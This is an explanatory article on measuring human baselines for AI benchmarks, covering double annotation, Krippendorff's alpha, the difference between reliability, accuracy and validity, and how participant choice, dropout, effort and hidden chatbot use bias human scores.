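# Human baselines for AI benchmarks: double annotation, Krippendorff's alpha and performance ceilings

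## What a human baseline measures

A human baseline is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same test questions that researchers give to an AI system. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the responses, and researchers use it to compare systems. The answer key is the set of answers that the benchmark's makers count as correct. An annotator is a person who answers or labels items for a study.

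*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a broader phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts a response as correct only if it is identical to the answer in the key. Exact match was the most common metric in the paper's review of 445 language-model benchmarks. Of these, 81.3% used it for at least part of the scoring, while 13.0% used human ratings.

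The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tests in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide notes that others often call this a benchmark.

### Why an AI score needs a human number beside it

Suppose an AI system scores 70% on a four-option test. A reader already knows that blind guessing would score about 25% and a perfect paper 100%, but can't tell from these figures how hard the questions are. A score of 70% is strong if specialists in the subject score 60%, but weak if schoolchildren score 95%. The network's guide recommends human performance as a baseline so that readers can tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor.

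*PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark on understanding social situations in videos, reports a human score of 85.27%. Five annotators each answered the same 300 randomly sampled questions from the benchmark, and 1,279 of their 1,500 answers matched the key. Their individual scores ranged only from 84.33% to 86.67%. Scores varied more across the benchmark's eight capabilities, with the annotators scoring 91.91% on one and 79.43% on another. An AI system that scored 80% overall would be about five points below these five people, but it might still beat them on particular capabilities.

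Most benchmarks offer no comparison with human performance. Bean and colleagues found one in 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed. That percentage depends on human judgment, because experts read each paper and filled in a questionnaire about it. On 46 papers reviewed twice, agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the figure is only precise enough to support "about a third".

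A human baseline is specific to the group tested. The *PsycheMME* figure describes five people working under one set of instructions, and a different group, or the same group with less time, could score differently. According to the entry on AI model evaluation in OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some researchers argue that a fair comparison requires identical conditions for people and models, while others would adapt the conditions to the different ways people and models process information.

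### Answering the items and judging material without a key

Researchers use "human annotation" for two different jobs. In the first, annotators answer the benchmark's items without seeing the answer key, and researchers mark their answers against it to get a human score like the one in *PsycheMME*. In the second, annotators label or grade material that has no key, and their judgments become the reference against which researchers measure a machine. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes this as the normal situation in labelling language data, where the annotators create the labels, so no earlier set exists to check them against. Researchers cannot compute a human accuracy score from these labels or grades alone.

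*T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that hold conversations, includes a labelling study in which people rated 60 conversations for coherence and helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the average ratings with those of an AI judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the conversations in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated, was 0.457 for coherence and 0.525 for helpfulness. These figures measure how closely the AI judge's ratings follow human ratings. They don't measure how well a person would do in the agent's place, which a human baseline for the benchmark would have to measure.

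When human judgment serves as the reference, its quality also needs evidence. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used the labels of three human coders to assess how well language models label texts from published studies. To check the coders' labels, the researchers compared them with those of the original annotators for three of the studies, and with those of subject specialists for texts from two others. They found no systematic evidence that these outside annotators disagreed with the coders more than the coders disagreed among themselves.

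Annotators can do the same task whether researchers want to measure human performance or check a benchmark's quality. For *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark in the Lao language, three annotators independently answered 500 questions as test-takers would, but the researchers compared their answers with one another to check the benchmark. They reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87, which measures agreement beyond chance among several people, not the percentage of correct answers. Similarly, *Beyond Description* (2025), a benchmark on fine-grained physical action, had three annotators answer 500 closed-ended questions and reported their agreement as evidence for the quality of the answer key.

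One benchmark may need both kinds of work. During the construction of *CrossCheck-Bench* (2025), a test of how AI systems handle conflicts between sources such as images and text, two annotators independently reviewed each sample. Their agreement, measured on a tenth of the samples, was 92.6%. Seven experts later completed the finished benchmark, and their mean score, not the agreement figure, is the human baseline.

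### An example with 200 questions

Suppose two people independently answer all 200 questions in a benchmark, each with four options, one of which the answer key marks as correct. They choose the same option on 194 questions.

This arrangement, in which two annotators answer the same item without seeing each other's answers, is called double annotation. Raw agreement is the share of doubly annotated items on which the two answers match, here 194 out of 200, or 97%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, will also be close to 1 if the answers are spread fairly evenly over the four options.

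In a study of this kind, "paired" answers are two answers to the same item, given by people working independently. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with backgrounds in AI research labelled reports about AI models, with two of them independently labelling a random subset. Of the 390 paired judgments, 333 (85.4%) matched exactly. If the two volunteers had discussed each report first, a match would have shown only that they had settled on an answer. Artstein explains that annotators should work independently because agreement should come from a shared understanding of the written guidelines, and discussing individual cases can produce agreement without that understanding.

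The 194 matches do not reveal either person's score. To find that, the researchers must compare all 400 answers with the key.

### Reliability, accuracy and validity

Reliability is the extent to which other annotators following the same instructions would give the same answers. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call this reproducibility and infer it from agreement among observers who work independently. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, which in practice means the share that match the answer key. Validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Hayes and Krippendorff list accuracy as one kind of reliability, but a benchmark study has to distinguish the two, because any of these three properties can be high while another is low.

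Reliability can be high while accuracy is low. Suppose two annotators answer ten questions about capital cities, and both believe that a country's capital is always its largest city. They both choose Sydney for Australia and Istanbul for Turkey. If none of the ten capitals is its country's largest city, the annotators agree on every question and score zero. *Reliability*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Stanford AIMS Lab, 2026), makes the same point with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

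Conversely, two annotators can both be highly accurate and still have a low Krippendorff's alpha, but only when most items have the same correct answer. Suppose four of 100 photographs contain a bird. One annotator spots the bird in two of the four, the other spots it in the remaining two, and both answer "no bird" everywhere else. Each is correct on 98 photographs, but they never agree that a photograph contains a bird, and their alpha is slightly below zero.

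A valid test can also produce low accuracy. People who have never studied organic chemistry will score low on a good organic chemistry exam, and those scores reflect what they know.

Finally, a test can have little validity even when the answers are accurate and reproducible. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes an imaginary coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial website. Repeated runs barely change the ranking of the models, but the top models are the ones whose training data included the website. Their answers are correct, but their scores measure memory of particular solutions. Human scores can have the same problem. If people can answer the questions in a reading test from general knowledge, without the passage, a human baseline of 95% is weak evidence of how well they read.

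These properties are still connected. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for demonstrating validity, and Artstein regards it as necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. The example of the photographs is consistent with this. Both annotators were 98% accurate without being reliable, but almost all of that accuracy came from photographs with no birds. Each annotator missed half the birds, so neither set of answers could have been used to list them.

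### Three numbers that people call the ceiling

Published studies apply the word "ceiling", or a phrase such as "upper bound", to at least three quantities.

A human baseline can measure agreement between people. For *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark on how efficiently AI agents complete tasks, two annotators judged which of two agent runs was more efficient and agreed on 78.3% of 23 comparisons. An automatic measure of efficiency agreed with one annotator on 52.2% and with the other on 60.9%. The researchers describe the automatic measure as falling below the "human-human ceiling".

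Another is human accuracy. The researchers behind *CrossCheck-Bench* call the mean score of their seven experts an "empirical upper bound" for comparison with models.

The remaining quantity is the highest score possible under the answer key. On a multiple-choice test with exact-match scoring, a system that matches the key on every question gets 100%, regardless of how well people score or how often they agree with each other.

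The same annotators can agree with one another at one rate and with the benchmark's answer key at another. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on automatically evaluating simulated crowd movement, reports that its annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time and with the key 80% of the time. This gap is unsurprising, because if two people each match the key on 80% of questions and make errors independently, both match it on only 64%. Agreeing on a few wrong answers would raise their agreement to 66%. If either figure is treated as a ceiling, a system that matched the key on 75% of questions would be above the first and below the second.

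In the 200-question example, agreement is 97% and the key allows 100%. Human accuracy remains unknown until somebody marks the 400 answers.

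## Choosing the people, and what changes when they are volunteers

A human score describes only the people tested, so the researchers in the 200-question example first have to choose whether to test members of the general public, students, annotators trained for the task, or professionals who do similar work.

"Human level" has no definite meaning until the researchers name the group they tested. Suppose members of the public score 35% on a set of tax questions, economics students 50%, trained annotators 70% and tax accountants 85%. An AI system that scores 60% is above human level by the first two measures and below it by the other two. All four scores are valid, but they have different uses. The public's score shows how hard the questions are for people without preparation, while the accountants' score matters most to a firm that wants to know whether the system could do their work.

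### Three groups on the same questions

In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the same 153 questions to three groups of twelve people. The benchmark covers abilities such as judging how sure to be of an answer and working out what another person believes. The high-school students (average age 17.0) scored 62.7 out of 100, the doctoral students (23.1) scored 65.8, and the IT engineers (27.6), all with at least a bachelor's degree, scored 66.7. The best of 18 AI models, the newest from August 2025, scored 66.8.

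That model scored four points above the high-school students and 0.1 above the engineers. The lead over the engineers is too small to be meaningful, since a different dozen engineers could easily have averaged a point more. The median model scored 57.9, below all three groups.

The overall scores also understate the differences between the groups. In a pilot, three people got everything right on two of the benchmark's 15 abilities (recognising one's own work and noticing misuse), so Li and colleagues dropped both from the human test and credited people with 100% on them. The overall score weights four broad dimensions equally, and weights every ability tested equally within its dimension. If the credited scores are weighted the same way, they carry 3/16 of the weight and add 18.75 points to every group's score. The four-point gap between engineers and high-school students then corresponds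 to about five points on the questions they answered. On individual abilities, the best and worst groups were 9.44 points apart on average, so the choice of group matters more for claims about one ability than for claims about the total.

### Specialists and the questions they receive

The word "expert" does not specify a field. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The benchmark has 405 questions from 33 subfields, and few scientists know more than a handful of these well, so the researchers assigned questions to experts by specialism. These experts had not helped to write the questions. They got about 20% right, and the models got between 14% and 26%.

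Of these experts, 74.4% held doctorates, 17.9% master's degrees and 7.7% bachelor's degrees. The percentages fit a group of 39 people, about seven of them physicists. Sehwag and colleagues describe the matching as fine-grained, with each expert working inside an area of active research, but their list of who covered what is looser. Zoology appears among the experts' fields for particle physics and quantum physics, and "digital technologies applied to education" appears for catalysis. One person can have several fields, so these entries don't prove that a zoologist answered questions about particle physics. But they make it unsafe to read the 20% as the score of specialists in each subfield, because any mismatch would have lowered it.

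Experts can also score low because of the questions. The experts rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. They got about 5% right when they thought prediction was impossible and about 80% right when they thought it was very feasible. The same experts would have set a far higher human baseline on a benchmark made only of the predictable questions.

A participant's seniority matters as well as their subject. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study in which Mercor, a company that provides expert work for AI, hired twelve accountants to work through four simplified versions of tasks from its own accounting benchmark. Each task required finding the right figures in a company's files, doing the month-end closing calculations, and delivering a table of results. The accountants averaged about 37%, with accuracy on the tasks ranging from 0% to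 about 90%. Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts.

Barton calls the participants junior accountants, although all were licensed and they averaged about five and a half years of experience. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. By their estimate, hiring mid-level accountants would have raised the human score by 25 points. Even 55% would have been well below the model's score, so the choice of group in this case affects the size of the gap but not the ranking.

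The study's conditions also limit how far the 37% generalizes. The licensed accountants worked on an unfamiliar company's files with no colleagues to ask. The task writers had originally set out to defeat AI models, and had added realistic but easily missed requirements that built on one another, so one overlooked number could ruin a score. Mercor also has a commercial interest in expert-built benchmarks, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study.

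### Adjusting a score to a wider population

If every convenient group is unrepresentative, researchers could try to estimate how people in general would have scored. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose to do this for the world's population. They start with published results from school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study. For each question, they give a language model the text, the correct answer, a description of the test-takers and the share who got it right. The model then estimates the share of the world's population that would get it right, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health, language and forgetting.

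One of their examples is a walking-speed problem that 19% of students solved in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. In the prompt, the researchers ask what percentage of all people alive in 2025 would solve it. They convert the estimated share *p* into a difficulty level, −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*), where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. An AI system's position on the scale would then be relative to humanity as a whole, whichever group took the original test.

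Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave language models the results of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and had them predict the results of everyone who took the same test. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Using the subgroup's own results unadjusted gave an average error of 6.8 points, so the best language model cut the error by more than half.

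On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the method did worse than no adjustment. The predicted success rates correlated with the true ones at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the unadjusted subgroup results correlated at about 0.83. The adjustment added noise to results that already tracked the full group fairly well. Even on ICAR, two of the five language models produced lower correlations than the unadjusted subgroups.

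Extrapolating to the whole world is harder than either check. In the checks, the subgroup was part of the group to be predicted, and everyone had chosen or been selected to take the same test. The largest original ICAR sample the study describes had a mean age in the mid-twenties, and its size alone does not make it representative of the world. Romero and colleagues also warn that language models have Western biases and that errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance. Their target population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so "human level" is easier to reach than it would be if the comparison were with healthy, educated adults. For now, a measured score from a clearly described group is better evidence than a world estimate, which belongs beside it with a separate label.

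### Volunteers who sit a test and volunteers who label

Li and colleagues and Mercor paid their participants. A research group with less money may ask for volunteers, as Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) did for *CaTS-Bench*, a benchmark that tests how well AI models understand time series, which are measurements taken in order over time, such as monthly sales. They recruited unpaid university students through academic networks. Each student received a form with 10 to 14 multiple-choice questions of one type, estimated to take three to six minutes, and was told not to use external tools.

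The students' scores were high, and they were ahead of every tested model on three of the seven kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Students | Best model tested |
|---|---:|---:|
| Choose the caption that fits a series | 81% | 96% |
| Choose the graph that fits a series and caption | 95% | 34% |
| Choose the series that fits a caption | 83% | 77% |
| Compare the amplitude of two series | 93% | 100% |
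| Decide which series peaks earlier | 85% | 100% |
| Compare the means of two series | 95% | 100% |
| Compare the variance of two series | 90% | 85% |

The models are older than today's, so the right-hand column is weak evidence about current systems. The makers had also removed questions that one model, Qwen 2.5 Omni, answered correctly, which favours people in a comparison on the remaining questions. The left-hand column is still evidence that unpaid students can do well on a short test. That evidence would be stronger if the account of the human study included the number of students and how many started but did not finish.

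In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, 16 volunteers with AI research backgrounds rated how much detail reports gave about matters such as bias or environmental impact, on a scale from 0 to 3. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 on 140 doubly annotated items from reports that accompanied a model's release, and 0.83 on 250 items from later reports. Across both sets, the two ratings were within one point of each other 96.2% of the time, although the pairs of volunteers varied from item to item.

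These results support using volunteers, because they show that people with relevant knowledge can apply a written guide consistently without a professional annotation contract. They don't show how well volunteers without a research background would have done.

### Who comes forward

Self-selection means that people decide whether to take part. An invitation to solve difficult puzzles attracts people who enjoy puzzles, and who are likely to be better at them than the people who ignore the invitation. This usually raises the score, but self-selection can lower it when the best-qualified people are also the busiest, as when senior doctors ignore a request and medical students accept it.

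Researchers can't detect self-selection from the answers alone, because the people who didn't take part gave none. They can compare the volunteers with the intended group on age, education and experience. They can also compare people who replied at once with those who replied only after a reminder. If the late repliers score lower, the people who never replied may score lower still.

Recruiting through friends and colleagues narrows the group further. Members of one laboratory have often taken the same courses and learned the same conventions. This tends to raise the score on academic questions, but may lower it on questions about trades or everyday life outside the university. The signs of a narrow group in the data are similar backgrounds, a small spread of scores and, most clearly, the same wrong answers.

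Recruiting volunteers through a few laboratories also makes their average score less precise than it would be for the same number of people recruited independently. Suppose four laboratories each supply ten volunteers, and 20% of the variation in scores lies between laboratories. A standard correction divides the sample size of 40 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, so the average is about as precise as one from 14 people recruited independently.

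### Who finishes

Volunteers can stop whenever they like, and those who find the questions hard have more reason to stop. Dropout therefore tends to push the score up. Suppose 40 volunteers start the 200-question test and 25 finish, with an average of 90%. If the other 15 would have scored 60%, the score for the whole group is

(25 × 90% + 15 × 60%) / 40 = 78.75%,

or about 79%. The researchers who report only the 25 complete forms overstate the group's score by 11 points, although every answer they marked was genuine.

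In a real study, the researchers wouldn't know the 60%, but they could still work out a range. If the missing 15 had guessed throughout a four-option test, they would have scored about 25%, and the group's score would be about 66%. If they had got everything right, the group's score would be about 94%. With a range this wide, the 25 complete forms can establish little by themselves.

Partially completed forms can reduce this uncertainty. If the 15 people who left had answered the first 30 questions, the researchers can compare their score on those questions with the score of the 25 who finished. Similar scores suggest that people left for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a lack of time. A gap like the one in the example is a clear sign of bias.

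Self-selection can add to the error. Suppose 400 students were invited, only the 40 who started the test responded, and the other 360 would have averaged 69%. The average for all 400 would then be about 70%, so the published 90% would be 20 points too high. About half of that error would come from dropout and the rest from self-selection.

A form that takes three to six minutes, like the one in *CaTS-Bench*, gives people little time to lose interest. Li and colleagues asked for three to five hours on a platform that didn't save progress automatically, and offered $70. Few volunteers would probably complete the same test unpaid.

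### How hard they try

People who don't care about the result make careless mistakes, which lowers their score. Suppose volunteers who would otherwise score 90% on a four-option test guess at random on a tenth of the questions. Their expected score falls to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 25%, or 83.5%. The signs of carelessness are very short response times, long runs of the same option, errors on questions that almost everyone gets right, and accuracy that falls towards the end. When only some people lose interest, scores also vary more from person to person, and pairs agree less often.

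Paying participants a flat fee doesn't solve the problem of low motivation, because it rewards speed. A participant who receives $70 earns about $23 an hour by finishing in three hours and $14 an hour by taking five. A bored volunteer can leave, so low motivation is more likely to appear as dropout among volunteers and as rushed work among people paid a flat fee. Volunteers who are curious about the subject may try harder than bored volunteers or people paid a flat fee.

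Li and colleagues excluded and replaced five of their paid participants after checking for implausibly fast answers and irregular scores. Three of the five were high-school students, so they had to recruit at least 15 people from that group to get twelve acceptable answer sheets. Excluding careless participants corrects a downward bias in the average, but the average becomes biased upward if people who tried and did poorly are excluded too. Someone who gets 8 out of 20 four-option questions right has a score that guessing could plausibly produce, even if they thought hard about every question. Researchers should therefore fix the exclusion rule before they see the scores, and report the average both with and without the excluded people.

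Comparing *CaTS-Bench* with *AwarenessBench* can't isolate the effect of payment, because the two studies also differ in their questions, length and participants. A controlled comparison would recruit one pool of people, assign them at random to paid and unpaid versions of the same test, and count everyone who started. If the researchers reveal the payment only after people have agreed to take part, any difference comes from effort and persistence. If they instead mention money in a random half of the invitations, the result also includes the effect of payment on who replies. A study that advertises for paid workers in one place and for volunteers in another mixes these effects.

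### What they know about the study

Volunteers recruited through colleagues often know what the researchers hope to find, which can raise or lower their scores. Someone who wants people to beat machines may concentrate harder or break the rules, while a friend who knows that the researchers want a difficult benchmark may give up early. On questions with a fixed correct answer, this knowledge can change volunteers' effort and honesty but can't give them skills they lack. It can more easily change how they rate things or describe themselves.

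The consent form for *CaTS-Bench* told students that their answers would help establish a baseline for comparison with language models. It is right to tell participants the purpose of a study, and the statement did not reveal which result the researchers wanted. Still, a student who knows the answers will be compared with a model's may try harder than one who thinks it is a routine quiz.

Participants' expectations could more easily bias one part of *AwarenessBench*, which asks people to rate how well 18 statements about their own thinking describe them and treats higher ratings as a sign of greater ability. Participants knew that the study compared people with AI, so anyone who wanted people to look good could raise the human score by choosing higher numbers. The instructions asked them to answer truthfully and not to guess which answers were expected. A stronger check would give a second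 group the same statements without mentioning AI. If that group rates itself lower but scores the same on factual questions, expectations are a likely cause of the difference.

### Chatbots that nobody sees

A participant at home can paste a question into a chatbot. The human score then moves towards the chatbot's score, which may be higher or lower than the person's own. In Mercor's study, if one of twelve accountants had secretly submitted perfect work from an AI model while the other eleven averaged 37%, the group's average would have risen to about 42%.

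The results of Zhou and colleagues allow a rough check on how many answers the students could have copied from a model. The students chose the right graph 95% of the time, while the best model tested did so only 34% of the time. Even if every answer the students worked out themselves was correct, no more than about 8% of their answers could have come from a model that weak. This assumes that the students had no access to a much better model. The check doesn't work for the caption questions, where one model scored 96% and copying from it would have raised the students' score of 81%.

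Li and colleagues prohibited chatbots, search engines and help from other people, but let participants choose when to work and use their own devices. Such a rule deters honest people but provides no way to detect anyone who breaks it. The overall scores would not reveal copying either, because the best model and the engineers scored almost the same. Scores on separate abilities are more informative, since the models were relatively strong on social questions and weak on questions about the limits of their own knowledge. A participant whose scores follow the same pattern is worth investigating.

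Mistakes shared with a chatbot are a better clue that a participant used it than shared correct answers are, because people who know the subject and good chatbots will both get most questions right. A participant who repeatedly chooses the same unusual wrong option as a particular chatbot is less likely to have worked independently. In written answers, near-identical wording from people who have never met is a similar sign. Neither proves misuse in a single case, because people and chatbots can be misled by the same question.

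Chatbot use also undermines double annotation. If two annotators paste the same questions into the same chatbot, they will agree on most items, including those the chatbot gets wrong. Krippendorff's alpha will be high even though both sets of answers came from the same source. A researcher who treats high agreement as proof of careful human work would then accept the answers that most need checking.

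### Why agreement between two similar volunteers does not cure the bias

Suppose the two annotators in the 200-question example are doctoral students in the same economics department, and the researchers want a score for adults in general. The students' 97% agreement is not evidence of how other adults would score.

Suppose one adult in ten has an education comparable to the volunteers' and would score 95%, while the others would score 60%. The average for all adults is then 63.5%. Two volunteers from the educated tenth could agree almost perfectly and both score 95%, which would make the baseline more than 30 points too high. Replacing one of them with another student from the same department would probably change neither the agreement nor the error.

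Doubling the test to 400 items would give a more precise estimate of how often these two students agree and how well they score. But both students come from one department, so researchers would need to test other kinds of people to learn how much the score depends on the choice of participants. Agreement may fall in a wider group, because people with different knowledge make different mistakes. The lower figure would describe the population more accurately, so it would not be a reason to return to the two students.

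The same limit applies to the 16 volunteers who labelled reports for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. Their alphas of 0.75 and 0.83 are evidence that people with AI research backgrounds can use the guide in similar ways, but journalists or civil servants might read the same reports differently.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to describe the participants exactly. "Human performance: 90%" could become "25 of 40 unpaid economics students, recruited by email at one university, finished the test and averaged 90%." This doesn't remove any bias, but it stops readers from applying the score to other groups of people. Recording how many people were invited, started and finished is almost as easy if the researchers plan for it before they send the invitations.

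Researchers can correct the score by following up on dropouts, though this costs more. In the example, they could choose six of the 15 leavers at random and pay them to finish. If all six returned and averaged about 60%, the researchers would have good reason to report roughly 79% for the group. An estimate based on six people would still be quite uncertain, and the researchers would have to say that the six returned because they were paid.

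Shorter forms reduce fatigue and dropout but require more people. If each volunteer answers 12 of the 200 questions, it takes 17 volunteers to get one answer to every question and 34 to get two independent answers. No volunteer then has a score on the whole test, and it is harder to separate differences between volunteers from differences between sets of questions. Researchers should assign the sets at random so that the most able volunteers are unlikely to all receive the same one.

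Background questions let researchers reweight a sample. Suppose 80% of the volunteers are graduates, who score 90%, and the rest score 70%, giving an average of 86%. If graduates make up only 30% of the intended population, the reweighted average is 76%. The method needs enough volunteers in every group, and can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as a love of puzzles. Volunteers also give up some privacy by answering. Zhou and colleagues collected no personal information, which protected the students but ruled out reweighting.

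Paying participants widens the choice of people, especially for long tests. Li and colleagues paid $70 each, or $2,520 for the 36 participants they kept, excluding recruitment and staff time. Professionals cost more. Barton estimates the accountants' labour at $10.35 for each scoring criterion they met, based on the median American accountant's wage. A team that can't afford this for a whole benchmark could pay a small, carefully chosen group to answer a random sample of the questions and give the same sample to volunteers. A large difference between the two scores would be a reason not to substitute volunteers for the paid group. A small difference would be encouraging, though with a dozen people in each group the true gap could still be several points.

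Supervision is the most direct way to keep participants from using chatbots. They can work in a room on computers without internet access, or be observed by video. A room costs money and excludes people who live far away or can't leave work, so it may bring back the narrow sample the researchers were trying to avoid. Video supervision lets more people take part, but it intrudes on their homes and can miss a second device. For a short, unpaid test, a workable compromise is to supervise a random subset of participants and compare their scores with those of the unsupervised group.

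## Running a test with two independent annotators per item

After choosing the annotators, the researchers set the instructions, tools and time limits, try the whole procedure in a small pilot, and train the annotators on items that aren't in the test. They then assign two annotators to each item, collect the answers without letting either annotator see the other's, and save a read-only copy. They compute agreement from that copy before settling any disagreements.

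### Matching the conditions

A human score is easiest to compare with a model's score when both are measured under the same conditions. For example, annotators should be able to search the web if the model can, and they shouldn't be able to leave a question blank if the model must choose one of four options. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI tests in chemistry and biology, asks developers to describe the conditions of the human test and report any differences from the AI test.

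In *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) gave people and language models nearly the same task. Their benchmark tests how each chooses between a company's rules and its business goals, for example when a customer wants a replacement for a product they broke themselves. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, read the same instructions as the models. They pressed a button to follow the rule, break it or refer the decision to a superior, while the models returned formatted text. The models also had to explain each decision. Even this small difference is worth reporting, because having to give reasons might change what somebody decides.

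In other studies, the differences are larger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared biology novices, experts and AI models in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. For one long virology task, they gave the novices the published paper behind the task, but the models had to find the relevant literature themselves. Comparing the novices' and models' scores on that task therefore favours the novices.

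Time limits are harder to match, because a model may answer in seconds a question that takes a person 20 minutes. Giving people the same number of seconds would mostly measure reading speed. It is better to set a limit that lets people finish at a normal pace, and to report that limit and how much computation the model used.

### Pilot and training

A pilot is a small trial run of the whole procedure. It exposes unclear instructions, faulty forms and unrealistic time limits while they are still easy to fix.

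A pilot can also show how many annotators each item needs. For *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, the researchers wanted the average rating of each drawing to have a reliability of at least 0.75. If ρ<sub>1</sub> is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of

ρ<sub>k</sub> = kρ<sub>1</sub> / (1 + (k − 1)ρ<sub>1</sub>).

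Setting this to at least 0.75 gives *k* ≥ 3(1 − ρ<sub>1</sub>)/ρ<sub>1</sub>. In an older collection of rated drawings, ρ<sub>1</sub> was 0.39 for creativity, which would require five ratings per drawing. The pilot had only 30 drawings, so its estimate of ρ<sub>1</sub> was uncertain, and the researchers planned for the low end of the plausible range. That required 12 ratings per drawing for creativity and eight for how recognisable the drawing was, and they collected 12 for both. Their reported reliabilities imply that the pilot's best estimate would have required only seven creativity ratings, so the other five protect against the pilot having overestimated ρ<sub>1</sub>. The formula applies to averaged ratings and can't be used to decide how many people should answer a multiple-choice question that has an answer key.

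Training items must stay out of the test because the annotators will already have discussed some of the answers. In *Development of the Observation Schedule for Children with Autism–Anxiety, Behaviour and Parenting*, the researchers left the training videos out of the agreement figures. The annotators also met about once a month to prevent drift, a gradual change in how a person applies the instructions. Such meetings don't threaten independence if the annotators discuss only the instructions and items for which both assigned annotators have already submitted answers.

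### How much training helped on SC-G4

*See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured its annotators' accuracy at three stages of their training. Its benchmark, SC-G4, has 1,835 questions designed to make GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer incorrectly. The annotators, undergraduates in English programmes, judged whether GPT-4's answer to each question was correct and then wrote or corrected the reference answer. They practised on 20 items and had to score 90% on a test before starting the real work.

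| Stage | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Untrained | Five people's first attempt at 20 items | 81% |
| Trained | The entry test of 100 items, all five people | 90.2% |
| Trained | The same test without the person who failed it | 92.5% |
| Formal annotation | First-round labels against the final, revised labels | 96.73% |

The rise from 81% to 90.2% suggests that training helped, but the items were different, and 20 items are too few to measure the starting accuracy precisely. Chen and colleagues describe the 81% as accuracy by majority vote, but a majority vote on 20 items can only score a multiple of 5%, so the figure looks more like an average over the five people's 100 separate answers.

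Leaving out the person who failed raised the average from 90.2% to 92.5% without making anyone more accurate. The two averages imply that this person scored 81%.

The 96.73% is best read as the share of first-round labels that stayed the same after revision, with about 3% changing. The researchers made the final labels by checking and revising the first-round labels, so any mistake the checks missed counts as correct. They reviewed a random 10% of the annotations and had an annotator redo everything if more than 5% of that person's work was unsatisfactory.

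These percentages are not comparable to GPT-4's score of 44.96%, because the people judged whether GPT-4's answers were right instead of answering the questions themselves. Someone who marked every answer "incorrect" would have been right about 55% of the time.

### Who shares items with whom

Researchers can have the same two people answer every item, use different pairs for different items, or give only a random subset of the items to a second annotator.

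| Design | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair | Every item on which these two people differ, and any steady difference between them | Which of the two is unusual, and how well other pairs would agree |
| Rotating pairs | An annotator who differs from everybody else | Problems within one pair, if that pair shares few items |
| Random subset | The approximate rate of disagreement in the whole benchmark | Most of the individual faulty items outside the subset |

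Having the same two people annotate every item is the simplest arrangement to organise, and it gives each person a score on the whole test. But if one of them consistently reads the instructions more strictly, the answers alone can't show which of them has misunderstood the instructions.

Rotating annotators among pairs solves this problem. Suppose four annotators share the 200 items in all six possible pairs, so that each pair gets about 33 items and each person answers 100. If one annotator disagrees with each of the other three on about seven shared items, while each pair of the others disagrees on about one, the researchers know whose work to check.

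Low agreement can be traced to one annotator only if annotators change partners. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, six annotators worked in three pairs and gave two labels to each of 180 items. Three pairs give a broader picture of agreement than one, but if each annotator keeps the same partner, you can't tell which of the two caused low agreement in a pair.

Rotation can also leave some pairs with too few shared items. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, nine clinicians formed eight pairs to assess 67 people for personality disorders. Each pair assessed between two and 19 people, and the researchers analysed only the four pairs that had assessed the most, which left out 14 of the 67 people. Krippendorff's alpha can pool answers from different pairs, so the overall figure can still include pairs with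 few items, but two shared items are almost useless for judging the individual annotators. Assigning each pair an equal share of the items in advance avoids this.

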